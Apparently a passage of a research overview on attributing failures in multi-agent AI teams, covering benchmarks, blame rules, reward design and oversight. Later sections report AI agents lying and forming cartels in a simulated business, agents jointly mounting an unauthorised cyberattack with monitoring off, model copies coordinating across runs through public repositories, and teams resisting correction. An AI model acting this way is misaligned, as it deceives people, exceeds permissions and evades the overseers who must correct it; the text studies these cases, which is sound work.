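To train a model for this, Zhang and colleagues needed many more labelled failures, which they made in two ways:

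1. They took failed runs and had a model that knew the right answer propose a small correction at each step in turn. After each correction, the team continued from there. The first correction that led to success marked the decisive error.
2. They took successful runs and corrupted one step. If the run then failed, the corrupted step was the cause.

This produced over 2,000 labelled runs, which the researchers used to train an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Half the reward was for naming the right member, and half was for coming close to the right step. An answer one step away earned 61% of the step reward, and an answer two steps away earned 14%.

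Two methods from October 2026 examine how errors spread through a team. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) work backwards from the wrong answer and mark where an error entered, passed between steps or disappeared. They also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves. This leaves at most four candidates. A model then judges, without rerunning the team, whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

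*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether members used one another's information correctly. In one example, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the pair as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. A method that only traced where the answer came from could attribute the mistake to the program.

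The table shows how often each method was right without access to the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Designed team: member | Designed team: step | Generated teams: member | Generated teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| A model reads the whole record once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
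| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |

Finding which member caused a failure is much easier than finding which step did. The designed team has only 58 runs, and the two newest methods differ in step accuracy by about one run. Some of the progress also comes from using a different model. Guo and colleagues' model, Jev, found the step in 50.0% of the generated teams' runs just by reading the whole record, so checking how members used information added 4 points.

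At these rates, a designer can use the answer to decide where to start looking, but shouldn't retrain or replace a member because of it. The method is cheap enough for routine use, since Guo and colleagues estimate that analysing 1,228 runs cost about $1.90.

### Clues that give away the answer

Scores are higher on failures that researchers create. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and inserting an error there. For one team design in it, Guo and colleagues' method identified the step where the error was inserted in 80.9% of the runs they tested.

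Inserting errors can leave clues unrelated to the mistake. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in 310 of 311 runs by one game-playing agent, the written reasoning stopped immediately after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, those models lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on these runs, lost at most 9. Guo and colleagues had to remove a similar clue, a log that revealed the inserted step in 636 of 811 runs.

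In a different benchmark, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple program that used only the words in one step at a time. Both were right in 50.3% of cases, but the program did better on inserted errors (65.7% against 48.1%) and far worse on natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). A designer choosing a method should therefore test it on failures the team produced itself.

### When two errors are needed for a failure

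Either coder could have prevented the leak in the booking system. Under the usual definition, all the blame goes to the coder whose part came first, whether that was the numbering or the booking page, even though the two mistakes are the same in either order.

The definition has the opposite problem when either of two errors is enough to cause a failure. No single step then meets the definition, unless correcting the first error also prevents the second. For example, if two unrelated modules each leak records, correcting one still leaves the other leaking.

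The table compares three ways of dividing blame between two errors. The second and third apply the ideas behind difference rewards and Shapley values.

| Rule | Both errors needed | Either error enough |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction prevents the failure | First 1, second 0 | Neither |
| Would correcting this error alone prevent the failure? | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

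Experts also disagree about what the team should have done. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently label every step in 289 runs. The experts differed about which step had caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect a team to search the web first, for instance, while another would accept starting with code.

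In and colleagues argue that benchmarks with one correct answer per run make models look worse at this task than they are. They report that when a model analyses a run several times, its answers cover many of the experts' different views. Their benchmark ranks steps by how many experts marked them as faulty. This is more useful to a designer than a single faulty step, because the designer has to decide what to repair. In the booking system, both repairs are worth making. A login protects patients even if somebody forwards a booking number, and random booking numbers limit the damage if the login fails.

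### Choosing what to change

The member that made the decisive error may have been following a bad instruction. *TRACE* (2026) includes a test case in which an agent sends a $45,000 invoice for ordinary payment without the required review by the purchasing department. The agent's instructions allow invoices under $50,000 to skip the review, but the company's current policy sets the limit at $25,000. Somebody has to correct the instructions rather than retrain the agent to be more careful. The correction will also improve any other agent that uses the same file.

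The context and permissions in the trace can suggest what to change first:

| What the trace shows | First thing to change |
|---|---|
| The member followed a wrong or narrow instruction | The instruction |
| The member never saw the information it needed | Its view, or the way messages reach it |
| The member knew what to do but repeatedly favoured what its reward measured | The reward, followed by retraining |
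| The member used access that its job did not require | Its permissions |
| The problem fell between two members' jobs | The division of responsibility, for example by adding a safety lead |

Changing one member's reward can also change how the others behave. Suppose a coder saves effort worth 1 by skipping the privacy work on a module but loses P if a reviewer catches it. The reviewer spends effort worth 1 on each check and earns R for each leak it finds. If P and R are both above 1, neither can settle on always doing the same thing. A coder that always skipped the work would attract constant checks, which would make it careful, and the reviewer would then have no reason to check. This is a version of what game theorists call the inspection game. At its only equilibrium,

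share of modules the reviewer checks = 1/P

share of modules where the coder skips the work = 1/R

| Change | P | R | Modules checked | Privacy work skipped | Leaks that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Double the coder's penalty | 4 | 4 | 25% | 25% | 18.8% |
| Double the reviewer's reward | 2 | 8 | 50% | 12.5% | 6.3% |

Doubling the coder's penalty lets more leaks through. The coder becomes more careful at first, so the reviewer finds fewer leaks and checks less often. Then the coder goes back to skipping the work. A designer who measured the result before the reviewer adapted would see only the improvement. If the reviewer's weights stayed frozen, the improvement would last. Real training may not settle at these exact rates, but the example shows why a designer should retest the whole team after changing one member, and again after further training.

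A correction can also have side effects in the member that receives it. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without either.

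Some corrections need no new training. Zhang and colleagues used their model to explain to failing teams what had gone wrong, then let the teams try again, for up to three rounds. This improved the teams' results by 4.8% to 14.2%. Feedback from CRITIC, an older method that used GPT-4.1, sometimes made a team's results worse. The tests measured success at tasks such as mathematics and coding, so they don't show whether such feedback would restore a constraint that the team had dropped.

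### Intervening while a team is working

People can limit the damage if they notice a problem and step in before the run ends. *CatchBench* (2026) distinguishes checks before a run, predictions during it and attribution afterwards, and limits how many false alarms a method may raise during the run. The limit matters because team runs can be long. In a run with 4,000 tool calls, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls would raise about 40 false alarms.

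To choose where to intervene, the overseer then has to know which earlier decision led to the current situation and which members' work depends on it, as Zhang explains. Suppose a hospital employee spots the consecutive booking numbers halfway through a run and tells the numbering coder to use random ones. If another coder has already written emails that accept only four-digit numbers, that coder's work will break unless someone tells it about the change. The coordinator may also reverse the correction later if its plan still contains the old design.

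In Zhang's survey of work up to May 2026, no method trained teams to accept human intervention during a run, and none used reinforcement learning to teach a team when to stop. Zhang suggests that C3's way of crediting single messages could in principle also estimate the effects of a human edit. A designer could also insert human corrections into training runs and reward the team only if its finished work follows them.

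Training each member to accept corrections may not make the team as a whole correctable. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group can resist correction even when every member accepts it. For example, each coder might stop when a person tells it to, but a coordinator told to keep eight coders running might replace every one that stops.

### Reports to people and outside review

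Members could also alert people, since they see the work as it happens. The decline in reporting among Avalon-M1's agents suggests that a designer can't assume they will. Sending reports directly to a person probably helps, since agents didn't act on colleagues' warnings in Shen et al.'s consultancies, and escalating to the manager didn't reliably help Srinivasan et al.'s teams. A designer can test a reporting channel by planting a privacy leak in some runs but not others, then counting the leaks reported and the false alarms.

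In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating worked together on a cyberattack against another company without permission. OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents is an important reason they deferred to one another. According to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring systems for these evaluations. The agents that joined in were probably already looking for ways to cheat, and Anderson suggests this may explain why none is known to have reported the attack.

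A reporting channel is therefore least reliable when most of a team has gone wrong together, which is especially likely when the agents are copies of one model. Anderson recommends using a different model to monitor the agents, ideally one from a different family.

Outside reviewers have little published information about how teams behave. According to Anderson, as of August 2026 the safety reports that developers release with their models contained almost no tests of several agents together, except for some basic tests for Claude Opus 5 and the simulated business competition. Zhang recommends that researchers publish complete, replayable traces, and supplies a standard format and a program that checks traces for missing fields and broken links. A hospital couldn't publish traces containing real patient records, but it could let reviewers inspect them on site or run the team on invented patients.

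Reviewers also need to compare runs. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5, it found that copies of the model had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. A reviewer who read each run separately could have missed this.
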